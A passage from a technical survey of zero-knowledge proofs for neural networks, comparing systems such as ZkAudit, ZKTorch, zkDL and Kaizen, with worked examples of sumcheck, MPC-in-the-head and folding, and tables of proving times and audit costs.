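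Developers can trade rows for columns and choose among many gates for the same operation. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the layout and the proof system together can change proving time by a factor of a thousand or more. A layout that writes out every dot product needs cells for every multiplication, so its size grows as n³ for matrices of width n. With sumcheck, the prover's extra work grows as n². A circuit can avoid the n³ growth by applying Freivalds' check to the product, provided the prover commits to the matrices before learning the random vector.

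### Which parts of Halo remain

Zcash runs Halo 2 with the inner product commitments described in the previous section. Most neural-network systems replace them with KZG, a scheme that Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010. Its setup picks a secret number τ and publishes curve points that hide 1, τ, τ² and so on. The commitment to a polynomial f is the point that hides f(τ). To show that f(x) = y, the prover commits to the quotient

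q(X) = (f(X) − y) / (X − x)

which is a polynomial only if y is correct. The verifier uses pairings to check that q(τ) × (τ − x) equals f(τ) − y without learning τ.

This check takes the same short time for a polynomial of any size, so Halo's deferred check is unnecessary here. It does require a trusted setup, but a less demanding one than the setup in the previous section, because the same parameters work for every circuit up to a maximum size. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use parameters from a public ceremony with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one of them destroyed their share of the secret. Their system, ZkAudit, does not use recursion. It could also run on inner product commitments, but they chose KZG because its proofs are smaller.

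ezkl, a toolkit that converts trained models into Halo 2 circuits, also uses KZG by default. ZKML, a compiler from 2024, supports both schemes. Neither merges proofs by accumulation. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, describe their own system as the first general-purpose prover for neural networks to do so, and it does not use Halo 2 circuits.

### From a first benchmark to compilers

*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), published in January by the company Modulus Labs, is an early comparison of provers on neural networks. It tests Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN on the same set of small, fully connected networks and reports how proving time and memory grew as the networks became larger and deeper. Only zkCNN, which relies on sumcheck, was specific to neural networks.

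The paper appeared on the cryptography archive ePrint in 2026, and people still cite it for the claim that proving a computation takes a thousand times as much work as running it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites measurements from the paper that give a different ratio. One small network took about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove with zkCNN, a factor of 75. Cao and colleagues concluded that production use would require a custom prover.

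Other developers kept the general-purpose library and improved the circuits. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) uses ezkl to prove a model's benchmark scores and credits it as the first to use Halo 2's table format for this purpose. A research group that included Daniel Kang followed in 2022, and ZKML came from the same line of work. ZKML's optimiser chooses the circuit layout for each model.

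ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Chen and colleagues, who put the model's size at 117 million parameters, repeated the test on a 64-thread server and measured 3,601 seconds. They also cite 159 seconds per token for ZKML on GPT-2, compared with 966 seconds for ezkl on a model with one million parameters. The GPT-2 computation was about seven times larger, so ZKML was roughly 40 times as efficient, if the hardware was comparable.

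Changing the network before proving it also reduces the prover's work. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) sets many weights of a trained model to zero, which reduces the number of constraints. It also rescales the weights so that the inputs to each activation function fall in a narrower range, which shrinks the lookup tables. With ReLU, for example, dividing a neuron's incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. For functions such as GELU, where this symmetry does not hold exactly, it uses optimisation to search for a good rescaling.

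Together these changes cut the prover's memory by 67 per cent and proving time by 46 per cent, and lower accuracy by about one percentage point. (These figures are from the abstract; the introduction swaps the memory and time percentages.) Both methods are applied to a model that has already been trained. During training, every update changes the weights and can widen the activation ranges again, so the trainer would have to build the zeros and the range limits into the declared procedure.

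### ZkAudit and the proof of gradient descent

ZkAudit is the main example of this family applied to training. The trainer first publishes a commitment to each training example, sorting the commitments so that the trainer can't choose their order. Public random numbers then determine the order in which training uses the examples. For each batch, the trainer proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Frozen layers, which are common in fine-tuning, need a proof of only the forward pass. At the end, the trainer publishes all the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

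The random order protects against a trainer who hides a backdoor by arranging the examples. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a version that derives the order from a hash of the dataset, so it needs no public source of randomness. But a trainer could then make small changes to the dataset until the hash gave a favourable order.

Most of the backward pass needs no new circuits. For instance, the backward pass of a convolution is another convolution with different inputs. The difficulty is precision, because an update multiplies a small gradient by a small learning rate, and coarse rounding can reduce the product to zero.

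Earlier circuits always rounded down. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest integer instead. To divide a by c, the prover supplies a result b and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c

For 17 divided by 10, the values are b = 2 and r = 4, since 44 = 40 + 4. Rounding down would give b = 1. The range check on r uses a lookup. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, changing only the rounding raised a small model's top-5 accuracy from 59.1 to 70.4 per cent.

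To compute softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, ZkAudit multiplies the exponentials of the scores by the scale a second time before dividing. Suppose the exponentials of two scores are 0.5 and 1, so the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. At a scale of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, and dividing each by their sum and rounding gives 0 and 1. Multiplying by the scale again first gives 333 and 667. ZkAudit also subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, which keeps the exponentials within the lookup table. Without these changes, training failed because values left the range the circuit could represent.

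The experiments covered image classifiers and a film recommender. The classifiers were versions of MobileNet v2, a compact network with about 3.5 million weights at its standard size. The recommender represents each user and each film by 100 numbers and feeds them through two small layers. Proving one step of gradient descent on a single example took the following times:

| Fixed-point scale | MobileNet v2, one image | Recommender, one example |
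|---|---|---|
| 2^11 | – | 3.2 s |
| 2^12 | 47.5 s | 5.5 s |
| 2^13 | 87.8 s | 10.5 s |
| 2^14 | 167.0 s | 23.8 s |
| 2^15 | 328.3 s | – |

The MobileNet time almost doubles with every extra bit of precision because the lookup tables double in length and the grid has to grow with them. When a table is longer than one backward pass requires, ZkAudit fills the spare rows with further passes.

These times are for one example, so proving a training step on a batch of 32 images could take up to 32 times as long, or almost three hours at the highest precision. Running the network forwards and backwards on one image takes under a billion multiplications, which a server processor can do in about a tenth of a second or less. By that rough estimate, proving the computation takes thousands of times as long as running it on the same processor.

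High precision was necessary for accuracy. At a scale of 2^15, the fixed-point classifiers came within 0.7 points of ordinary floating-point training on all three image datasets:

| Dataset | Training images | Fixed-point accuracy | Floating-point accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases (23 classes) | 15,557 | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Flowers (102 classes) | 1,020 | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Cars (196 classes) | 8,144 | 49.8% | 50.4% |

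The recommender, trained on 900,188 film ratings, matched floating-point training at a scale of 2^13.

### What a whole audit costs

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit as low as $10 for a recommender and $108 for an image classifier. Each figure covers only the proof that answers one question about the model, not the company's earlier proof of training. The $10 audit checks whether a recommender ranks an item lower than it should, using 14,979 random samples to estimate the item's rank to within one percentage point. A less precise check with 600 samples costs $0.42. The $108 audit compares every image in the flower dataset with a copyright holder's work, at about ten cents an image.

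Proving the training costs more. The cheapest run that stayed within one per cent of floating-point accuracy would cost an estimated $282 to prove. That is 219 hours, or nine days, at the $1.286 an hour the group paid for its cloud machine. The group performed the training and estimated the price of the proofs from the measured times, without generating a proof for every step.

The most expensive example is an audit that trains the recommender twice, with one input or setting changed, to see how its recommendations differ. It costs $8,456, which pays for 274 days on one machine. At the measured 10.5 seconds per example, a single pass over the ratings would take 109 days and cost about $3,400, so each of the two training runs gets little more than one pass. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the price with the $13 million average for a financial audit of a large listed company. The comparison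 favors their audit, because the recommender is far smaller than the systems such companies run.

ZkAudit does not merge its proofs, so the verifier has to check every one. Each MobileNet proof is 9 kilobytes and takes 10 milliseconds to check, so a million of them would take up 9 gigabytes and need almost three hours. Having more proofs also raises the chance that at least one false proof passes. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that runs of millions of steps lose about 25 of the 128 bits of security that Halo 2 provides.

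They expect folding to reduce the prover's work at least tenfold, but they did not implement it. Their estimate is plausible, since Nova's measurements showed a 24-fold difference between folding a step and compressing it into a separate proof. Even with folding, the prover would still have to commit to the whole grid at every step.

### ZKTorch and Mira

ZKTorch breaks a network into small operations instead of putting it all in a single grid. Chen and colleagues call these operations basic blocks. Each one, such as an addition, a matrix product or a lookup, is proved with a protocol designed for it. Twenty kinds of block cover 61 common layer types. The prover commits to every input, output and intermediate tensor with KZG, and each block's proof shows that its output commitment follows from its input commitments.

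Some blocks require very little work from the prover. With KZG, the commitment to a sum is the sum of the commitments. ZKTorch processes a fixed matrix, such as the weights of a trained model, once during setup. Proving its product with a vector then takes a number of operations proportional to the width n, even though the multiplication itself takes n². The lookup protocol also does its heavy computation in advance, and its proving time does not depend on table length.

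A large model produces up to 100,000 such blocks, and sending a separate proof for each would make the whole proof very long. ZKTorch merges these proofs with a folding scheme from Beal and Fisch's *Mira*. Earlier folding schemes had to write the pairings in a pairing-based proof into a circuit, which takes a lot of computation. *Mira* folds the pairing equations directly.

The method resembles Nova's. A pairing check confirms a product of hidden numbers, such as f × h = g. Suppose one proof contains 3 × 4 = 12 and another 2 × 5 = 10. With the random number 10, the prover adds ten times the first set of values to the second, which gives f = 32, h = 45 and g = 130. These no longer satisfy the original equation, but they satisfy a relaxed one:

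f × h = u × g + e

Here u = 10 + 1 = 11, and the error term e is 10, so both sides equal 1,440. In Mira the values are curve points that hide the numbers, and the pairing carries out the multiplication. The prover therefore folds a few points per proof instead of the long lists of witness values behind them.

Mira adds one new proof at a time to a running total. Chen and colleagues observed that a new proof is a running total with u = 1 and e = 0, so the prover can merge any two totals. It can then combine the proofs in a tree, with many processor threads working at once. This reduced proving time by a factor of 6.2 for the language model GPT-J, from 8,663 to 1,398 seconds, but only by a factor of 1.3 for the smaller model BERT.

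For BERT, rewriting the network before proving it had a much larger effect, cutting the time from 52,977 to 880 seconds. Rewriting removes rearrangements of data that are slow to prove and replaces groups of operations with single ones. For example, it reduces the number of lookups needed for the activation function GELU from six to one.

On GPT-2, ZKTorch took 599 seconds where ZKML took 3,601 on the same machine. Its times for larger models need some care:

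| Model | Parameters | Input | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2 tokens | 23 minutes |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 1 token | 44 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | one 224 × 224 image | 1.7 hours |
| 3D-UNet | 19 million | one 128 × 128 × 128 scan | 6.6 days |

The two smallest models took the longest to prove. After setup has processed the fixed weights, proving time depends mainly on the amount of intermediate data, and an image or a scan produces far more than a single token. The time for one token therefore doesn't show how long a prompt with thousands would take. Checking a proof is also slower than in Halo 2, at 100 seconds for LLaMA-2-7B and four hours for 3D-UNet. Chen and colleagues ran all these tests on a server with 4 terabytes of memory.

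Xia and colleagues measured ZKTorch independently in their comparison of provers. A block of two layers, each 8,192 wide, took 400 seconds and 47.8 gigabytes of memory on a CPU. Commitments took 56 per cent of the proving time, and generating the witness took 14 per cent. One-off setup took about a fifth of the total running time. The proof was 14.9 kilobytes and took 0.07 seconds to check.

If both weight matrices are square, the block holds 134 million weights, and the prover used about 356 bytes of memory per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would need about 2.5 terabytes, which is consistent with the size of the server Chen and colleagues used.

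### Where training becomes too large

ZkAudit works for networks of a few million weights and for training runs that process thousands or tens of thousands of images. Beyond that, computing time is the first limit. Proving one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take 704 days on one of the group's machines at the lowest MobileNet precision in the table, and 13 years at the highest. Many machines could share the work, but the pass would still cost about $22,000 at the lowest precision and $150,000 at the highest. Training a classifier from scratch normally takes dozens of passes.

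For language models, memory becomes a barrier even for a single step. In the 4,096-wide layer from the earlier sections, each matrix product takes 34 billion multiplications. A grid containing all of them uses two 32-byte cells per multiplication, or 2.2 terabytes for one product in one layer. A prover could split the product across many smaller circuits, but it would still have to commit to all those cells. Memory was sufficient for GPT-2, but ZKML took an hour to prove a forward pass on a short input. A training step has three times as many matrix products, so proving 10,000 steps, each on one such input, would take more than three years.

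ZKTorch avoids the giant grid, but only for inference. Its matrix products are fast to prove only when the weights stay the same from one proof to the next. In full training, each step produces new matrices, so the prover would have to repeat the setup work for them or use the slower block for matrices that change. It would also have to commit to the gradients and updated weights, and commitments already take more than half of its time.

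## Training proofs without recursion: logistic regression and zkDL

ZkAudit and ZKTorch apply general-purpose proof techniques to neural networks. In 2023, two research groups instead designed proofs specifically for training, without chaining them. One group reduced the prover's work on each multiplication in logistic regression. The other worked on neural networks and found a way to prove ReLU with less work and to prove all layers at the same time.

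*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined the zero-knowledge proof of training. It must be a sound, zero-knowledge proof that a public training procedure, run on the committed dataset, outputs the committed model.

The definition applies to any model, but the group built a proof only for logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers explain that succinct zero-knowledge proofs take far too much computation to produce for a process as large as training. They therefore used MPC-in-the-head, which requires much less computation from the prover.

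### MPC-in-the-head

Multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute on data that none of them can see in full. Ishai, Kushilevitz, Ostrovsky and Sahai showed in 2007 how to turn such a computation into a proof. The prover simulates all the parties itself, commits to a record of what each one did, and opens some of the records for the verifier.

Suppose the prover wants to show that two secret numbers have the product 15, working modulo 101. The numbers are 3 and 5. The prover splits each into three random shares that add up to it:

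| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 3 | 40 | 70 | 95 | 3 |
| Shares of 5 | 12 | 30 | 64 | 5 |
| Shares of the product | 96 | 37 | 84 | 15 |

Multiplying the two sums gives nine products of shares, and each party computes three of them. Party 1 uses its own shares and those of party 2, and gets 40 × 12 + 40 × 30 + 70 × 12 = 2,520, which is 96 modulo 101. Party 2 does the same with party 3's shares, and party 3 with party 1's. (Each party also adds a random mask to its result. The masks cancel in the sum.)

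The verifier now picks a party at random, say party 1. The prover opens the records of parties 1 and 2, and the verifier recomputes the 96. The verifier learns nothing about the secret from the shares 40 and 70, because the third share could bring the total to any number. If the prover has cheated, at least one party's record is wrong, so the verifier catches the cheating with probability at least one third. After 219 repetitions with fresh shares, a cheating prover's chance of success is below 2^−128. Variants with more parties need fewer repetitions.

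The prover is fast because it uses only ordinary arithmetic and hashing, with no elliptic-curve operations or Fourier transforms. It can also work through the computation in order and discard old values, so its memory use need not grow with the length of the run.

The proof is long, however, because it has to contain party 2's result for every multiplication in every repetition. The verifier can recompute party 1's result but not party 2's, which depends on party 3's hidden shares. Additions need no entry in the proof, because each party adds its own shares. A dot product needs only one, because each party can sum its products before recording the total.

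### The logistic regression proof

Logistic regression suits this method well because it consists almost entirely of dot products. It applies a nonlinear function only once per record, while a neural network applies one at every neuron.

Garg and colleagues combined MPC-in-the-head with techniques from succinct proofs, which shortened the proof at the cost of some extra proving time. They tested the result on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, a dataset of 4 gigabytes. Part of the work doesn't depend on the data, and another part depends on the data but not on the model, so a trainer can do both in advance:

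| Phase | Prover | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the data but not on the model | about one hour | a few seconds |
| Depends on the data and the model | under 10 minutes | under half a minute |

The proof for all the phases together took up less than 350 megabytes, under a tenth of the size of the dataset.

One pass over these records takes about 537 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second. If the run was a single pass, proving it took thousands of times as long as training, and checking the proof also took longer than training. The proof keeps the trainer's data private, but in that case it doesn't save the verifier any work.

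The proof covers the whole training run, and the verifier receives it along with commitments to the data and model. Proof size and checking time grow in proportion to the number of steps, but the prover's memory use does not. For logistic regression the growth is slow, since each step updates only 1,024 weights. In a neural network with 10 million weights, the gradient of each weight is a separate dot product over the batch. Plain MPC-in-the-head would need at least one number per dot product, or 80 megabytes per step at 8 bytes a number. A run of 100,000 steps would produce 8 terabytes, before counting repetitions.

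The researchers called their system a first step and said the next task was to support models beyond logistic regression. Later work has kept their definition but not their protocol. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) apply the definition to deep networks in a system called Kaizen. Tan, Gascón and colleagues prove that the model is close to the optimum, instead of proving every training step, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*.

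### ReLU from its bits

Sun and Zhang (2023) based *zkDL* on sumcheck because they wanted short proofs for neural networks. When they tested a general-purpose sumcheck prover, it spent more than 90 per cent of its time splitting numbers into bits, which it must do to find the sign for ReLU. They also rejected lookup tables, which they thought would take too much memory at the precision training requires.

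Their replacement, zkReLU, still uses bits, but the prover commits to them directly and uses them for several purposes at once. In a small example, values have six bits, with the weights −32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The scale is 4, so after each product the prover must divide by 4 and round. Two neurons have the inputs 22 and −9, and the error signal arriving at both is 13:

| | Bits | Divided by 4 and rounded |
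|---|---|---|
| Input 22 | 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 6 |
| Input −9 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 | −2 |
| Error signal 13 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 | 3 |

The first bit gives the sign. The first four bits, read with the weights −8, 4, 2 and 1, give the value divided by 4 and rounded down. Adding the fifth bit rounds to the nearest integer instead. For 22 this gives 5 + 1 = 6.

ReLU and its gradient then need only multiplication:

output = (1 − sign bit of the input) × rounded input

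gradient = (1 − sign bit of the input) × rounded error signal

The first neuron outputs 6 and passes back a gradient of 3, while the second outputs and passes back 0. Each neuron's forward and backward equations use the same committed sign bit, so the trainer cannot treat a neuron as active in the forward pass and inactive in the backward pass.

The trainer must also prove that every committed "bit" is 0 or 1. In a finite field, only those two numbers satisfy b × b = b, so one more sumcheck can verify this for all the bits. Each number in the allowed range has only one six-bit representation, so the trainer can't choose between different sets of bits for it. As with the weights, the trainer must commit to the bits before seeing the verifier's challenges.

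Six equations describe ReLU in the forward and backward passes. The verifier combines them with random coefficients so that a single sumcheck covers them all. For D inputs of B bits each, the messages total about 3 log₂ D + 5 log₂ B field elements. In a layer 4,096 wide that processes 2,048 tokens, D is 2^23, so with 32-bit values the messages total about 3 kilobytes. The proof also needs one opening of the commitment to the bits.

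The prover's work grows with D × B, whereas the general-purpose method needed on the order of D² × B operations per layer, but it is still substantial. The same layer has 8.4 million ReLU inputs and as many error signals, or 537 million bits in total. The bits fit in 67 megabytes at first, but after the first round of sumcheck the prover holds half as many field elements of 32 bytes each, which take up 8.6 gigabytes for this one layer.

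### Proving all layers and steps together

In GKR, the prover can't check a layer until it has the claim from the layer above. Sun and Zhang noticed that ReLU already breaks this dependency. The committed bits fix the values on both sides of each ReLU, so the prover can check the arithmetic of any layer without waiting for another. Commitments to the weights before and after each update likewise let the prover check each training step independently.

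Their layout, FAC4DNN (short for "flat arithmetic circuit for deep neural networks"), stacks operations of the same kind from different layers and steps and proves them in one sumcheck. Take two products, 3 × 4 = 12 and 2 × 5 = 10. The verifier picks the random number 3 and, as in the first section, blends the results with the weights −2 and 3, which gives −24 + 30 = 6. The prover blends the factors and the weights at a general position t:

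g(t) = (5t − 2)(3 − t)(4 + t)

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −24 + 30 = 6. It then picks t = 2 and computes g(2) = 48. The weight 5t − 2 is now 8, so this round has reduced the two products to one claim, that the blended factors, 1 and 6, have the product 48/8 = 6.

The same method works for matrices. An 8-layer network trained for 1,024 steps has 8,192 forward products, and 13 extra rounds reduce them to a single product. The order in which training performed them doesn't matter. Some stacks have different contents, and the prover needs a further sumcheck to merge claims about them. For example, the backward pass computes no error signal for the input data, so one of its stacks lacks the first layer. The prover must also pad layers of different sizes with zeros.

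Stacking layers and training steps into one proof suits a GPU, which is fast only when thousands of threads do the same operation on different data. The last rounds of a sumcheck have too few terms to keep a GPU busy. A stacked proof goes through these short rounds once, instead of repeating them for every layer of every step as a layer-by-layer proof does.

The first version of Sun and Zhang's paper says the gain is a proving time shorter by a factor of the network's depth, but this holds only if the hardware can work on all the layers at once. The total number of operations stays about the same, so a GPU that is already fully occupied gains little from further stacking.

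### What zkDL covers and costs

A zkDL proof shows that each weight update was computed correctly from the committed data and the previous weights, including the forward and backward passes. The security proof in the first version assumes that ReLU is the only operation that additions and multiplications cannot express. Its worked example uses the squared error as the loss, whose gradient is a subtraction. Softmax, which nearly all classifiers use, and the square roots in the Adam optimiser would need additional protocols.

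Sun and Zhang also assume a verifier, such as a government, that follows the protocol and reports its verdict honestly. The verifier receives commitments to the data, weights, gradients and bits, and then exchanges messages with the trainer. As a by-product, the first version lets a copyright owner confirm that an image is not in the training set. This check took 0.05 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images.

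The two versions report different networks, both trained on CIFAR-10:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 8 |
| Weights | over 200 million | over 10 million |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Proving time per step | under 1 minute | under 1 second |

In the first version, the proof for one step was under 20 kilobytes. Sun and Zhang report improvements of more than 40 times in proving time and 10 times in proof size over proofs based on ordinary bit decomposition.

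The revised version's timings come from an A100, a data-centre GPU. A training step of the 10-million-weight network takes about 1.9 billion multiplications, which the same GPU can do in roughly a millisecond. Proving a step therefore takes up to about a thousand times as long as computing it on the same chip. ZkAudit took at least 47.5 seconds to prove a MobileNet step with fewer than a billion multiplications. Some of that difference is due to the GPU, since ZkAudit ran on ordinary server processors.

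The test network was also an easy case because it was fully connected. A convolutional network, the usual choice for images, reuses each weight at many positions, so it has far more ReLU inputs per weight. zkDL's design includes convolutions, but Sun and Zhang give no timings for convolutional networks. The batch was small too. If its layers are equally wide, the 8-layer network has about 20 weights for every ReLU input, compared with two in the 4,096-wide layer, so the bits would take up a much larger share of the work in a language model.

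### Where the missing recursion begins to matter

Stacking partly replaces recursion, because one proof covers many steps. The sumcheck messages grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the commitments grow faster. Sun and Zhang build on Hyrax, a commitment scheme that needs no trusted setup. A Hyrax commitment to d numbers consists of about √d curve points, so stacking 1,024 steps makes the commitment 32 times as large. The verifier's work also grows with √d.

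Stacking steps does not reduce the prover's memory use. All the steps in a stack share the same random challenges, so the trainer must save the weights after every step and commit to all of them before the proof can start. At 4 bytes per weight, 1,024 steps of the 10-million-weight network require 41 gigabytes for the weights alone. Sun and Zhang tested stacks of 1 to 1,024 steps and found that proving time per step levelled off when GPU memory became the limit.

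A longer run has to be split into several stacks, each starting from the weights that the previous one ended with. Suppose a stack can hold 10 billion weights, or 40 gigabytes, and a curve point takes 48 bytes. The weight commitments for one stack then take up 4.8 megabytes. For a run of 100,000 steps, with proving time in proportion to the number of weights, this gives:

| Weights in the model | Steps per stack | Stacks | Weight commitments | Proving time on one A100 |
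|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100 | 480 MB | up to 28 hours |
| 100 million | 100 | 1,000 | 4.8 GB | up to 12 days |
| 1 billion | 10 | 10,000 | 48 GB | up to 116 days |

These figures are optimistic because gradients and bits also need memory and commitments. For the smallest model, recursion begins to matter at about a thousand steps. One pass over CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 64 takes 782 steps and fits in one stack, but two passes do not. Once a run needs more than one stack, the verifier's data and work grow in proportion to the run's length. At a billion weights, a stack holds only ten steps, so stacking saves the verifier little.

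A hundred GPUs can prove a hundred stacks at the same time because no stack's proof depends on another's, unlike the links of a recursive chain. To do this for the billion-weight model, the trainer would have to store 400 terabytes of intermediate weights. The trainer also has to decide in advance where each stack ends, whereas Kaizen, as Abbaszadeh and colleagues describe it, leaves the number of training steps open.

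## Kaizen and the recursive proof of deep network training

With zkDL, once a training run no longer fits in one stack, the verifier's work grows with the length of the run. Kaizen also uses sumcheck but adds recursion, so the verifier checks one short proof however long the run was. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) describes a test of Kaizen on a convolutional network with 10 million weights, the fullest test so far of recursion on neural-network training.

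### One training step

The trainer first commits to the dataset and the starting weights. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The trainer computes the new weights from the old ones and a batch of data, and commits to them.
2. A GKR proof shows that the new weights follow from the old weights and the batch.
3. A recursive proof shows that this GKR proof is valid and that the recursive proof from the previous step was valid too.

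After any step, the trainer can publish the latest commitment and the latest recursive proof, or carry on training.

GKR works backwards from a computation's output, which for a training step is the new weights. In the small layer from the first section, W had rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), and its gradient had rows (5, 5) and (4, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights had rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.6, −1.2). At position (3, 2), the new weights blend to −8. The prover claims that the old weights blend to −9 there and the gradient to −10, and the verifier confirms that −9 − 0.1 × (−10) = −8.

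The gradient is a matrix product, so a sumcheck reduces the claim of −10 to one claim about the error signals and one about the layer's inputs. The claim about the error signals leads through the backward pass to the loss, and from there through the forward pass to the images in the batch. The claims that remain are all about tables the trainer has committed to, which hold the weights, the batch and auxiliary values such as signs and rounding remainders.

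### Checking a GKR proof inside another proof

For the recursive proof, the prover has to write the GKR verifier as a circuit, and most of the circuit's constraints come from hashing rather than arithmetic. If the proof for one step contains 100 sumchecks of 25 rounds each, checking the 2,500 rounds takes perhaps tens of thousands of multiplications. Each round also needs a random challenge, which comes from a hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, takes roughly 25,000 constraints per call because it works on single bits, so the challenges would need over 60 million constraints. Hash functions designed for circuits take a few hundred constraints per call, which brings the total below a million.

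Opening the commitments takes even more work, and each training step has several tables to open. With a hash-based commitment, the verifier checks random positions in the encoded table and recomputes a path of hashes from each one to the root. At 500 positions and 20 hashes per path, one opening takes 10,000 hashes, four times as many as all the sumchecks together. With a Hyrax commitment to 10 million weights, one opening takes an MSM over roughly 3,200 curve points.

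Abbaszadeh and colleagues reduce this work with aggregatable polynomial commitments, which let the prover merge claims about different polynomials. Suppose one step leaves the claim that a polynomial f equals 5 at some point, and the next step leaves the claim that g equals 7 at the same point. With the random number 10, the prover combines these into the single claim that f + 10g equals 75 there. If f is really 6 at that point, the combination equals 76 and the final opening fails. If the claims are about different points, an extra sumcheck can first reduce them to claims about a common point. As in Halo, the circuit only has to check that the merging was correct, and the prover can leave the computationally intensive opening until the end.

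Commitments also reduce the work of linking the steps. A direct use of Nova would hash all 10 million weights twice per step, at 150 constraints per weight each time, which adds three billion constraints. With Kaizen, the circuit can instead compare the short commitment to the weights at the end of one step with the commitment at the start of the next.

### The benchmark

The test network was VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, trained with a batch size of 16. Two sets of results are in circulation, because Abbaszadeh and colleagues revised the paper after the first preprint:

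| | First preprint, February 2024 | Latest version, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per step | 22 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Speed relative to generic recursive proofs | 43 times faster | 24 times faster |
| Prover memory overhead relative to generic recursive proofs | at least 224 times lower | 27 times lower |
| Proof size | 1.36 MB | 1.63 MB |
| Verification time | 103 ms | 130 ms |

The July figures replace the earlier ones. Proof size and verification time do not depend on the number of steps or the dataset size.

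"Generic" here means recursion with general-purpose proofs not tailored to gradient descent. The ratios imply that the baseline took about 16 hours per step in February and six hours in July, a larger speedup than Kaizen's. The revision note mentions corrected R1CS sizes. R1CS is the constraint format that Nova and many other general-purpose provers use, so a lower constraint count for the baseline probably explains much of the change.

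Six hours is plausible for such a baseline. VGG-11's convolutional layers take about 153 million multiplications in the forward pass for each 32 × 32 pixel image. A training step takes three times as many per image, or about 7.3 billion for a batch of 16. With one constraint per multiplication, proving a step at Nova's measured rate would take two hours, and ReLU, rounding and hashing the weights would add to that.

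A server processor can do 7.3 billion multiplications in a second or less, so Kaizen's proof takes at least 900 times as long as running the step on one.

The headline time may also exclude the time spent committing to the weights, which the trainer has to do at every step because the weights change. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing finished language models, lists 882 seconds of proving for Kaizen and a separate 218 seconds for the commitment. If the 882 seconds don't include the 218, a step takes about 18 minutes.

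CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 3,125 batches of 16. At 15 minutes per batch, proving one pass over the data takes about 33 days. At 18 minutes, it takes about 39 days.

### Merging the steps in a tree

The July version adds an evaluation of tree-shaped recursion, which removes most of the waiting in a sequential chain. The trainer proves each step separately. Recursive proofs then merge neighbouring stretches, first steps 1 and 2 and steps 3 and 4, then steps 1 to 4, and so on. Each merge must confirm that both proofs are valid and that the left stretch ends with the same committed weights that the right stretch starts from.

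A tree over 3,125 steps has 3,124 merges on 12 levels. With one machine per step, the trainer could prove a pass over CIFAR-10 in about three and a quarter hours instead of 33 days. This assumes that proving a step takes 15 minutes and that a merge takes just as long, which is probably too pessimistic. The trainer would first have to finish the pass and store the weights after every step, which would take 125 gigabytes at 4 bytes per weight.

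A tree can also make better use of a single machine's cores. Chen and colleagues proved GPT-J inference six times faster by merging proofs in a tree, although they folded small proofs rather than checking complete ones.

The tree also improves security, because it reduces the recursion depth from 3,125 levels to 12, and the standard security argument for recursion weakens with depth. The trainer can still extend the run later. After 13 steps, for example, it can keep one proof for the first eight steps, one for the next four and one for the last step, and merge them when it needs a single proof.

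### Why zkDL is so much faster

zkDL took less than a second per step for a network of about the same size, so it was at least 900 times as fast:

| | Kaizen | zkDL |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-11, convolutional | 8 fully connected layers |
| Weights | 10 million | over 10 million |
| Batch size | 16 | 64 |
| Multiplications per step (estimate) | 7.3 billion | 1.9 billion |
| ReLU inputs per step (estimate) | 2.4 million | 0.5 million |
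| Proving time per step | 15 minutes | under 1 second |
| Sent to the verifier for 3,125 steps | 1.63 MB | about 16 MB of weight commitments, plus the proofs |

The difference in architecture accounts for a small part of the gap. VGG-11 needs about four times as many multiplications and five times as many ReLU inputs as the other network because of its convolutions, despite its smaller batch. A sumcheck prover's work grows with the amount of data, and the two networks have about the same number of weights. Architecture therefore accounts for a factor of five at most, which leaves a factor of about 180 unexplained.

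Hardware probably accounts for most of the rest. Sun and colleagues ran zkDL on an A100 GPU. Kaizen's prover appears to run on a CPU, since VeriDP, a later CPU prover, reuses some of Kaizen's sumcheck and GKR code, though Liang and colleagues list Kaizen as having no public implementation. GPU provers are often tens of times faster than a many-core server and can be hundreds of times faster than a single core. If the GPU made zkDL 30 times faster, recursion and other differences would account for the remaining factor of six. If the speedup was closer to 200 times, hardware and architecture would explain the whole gap.

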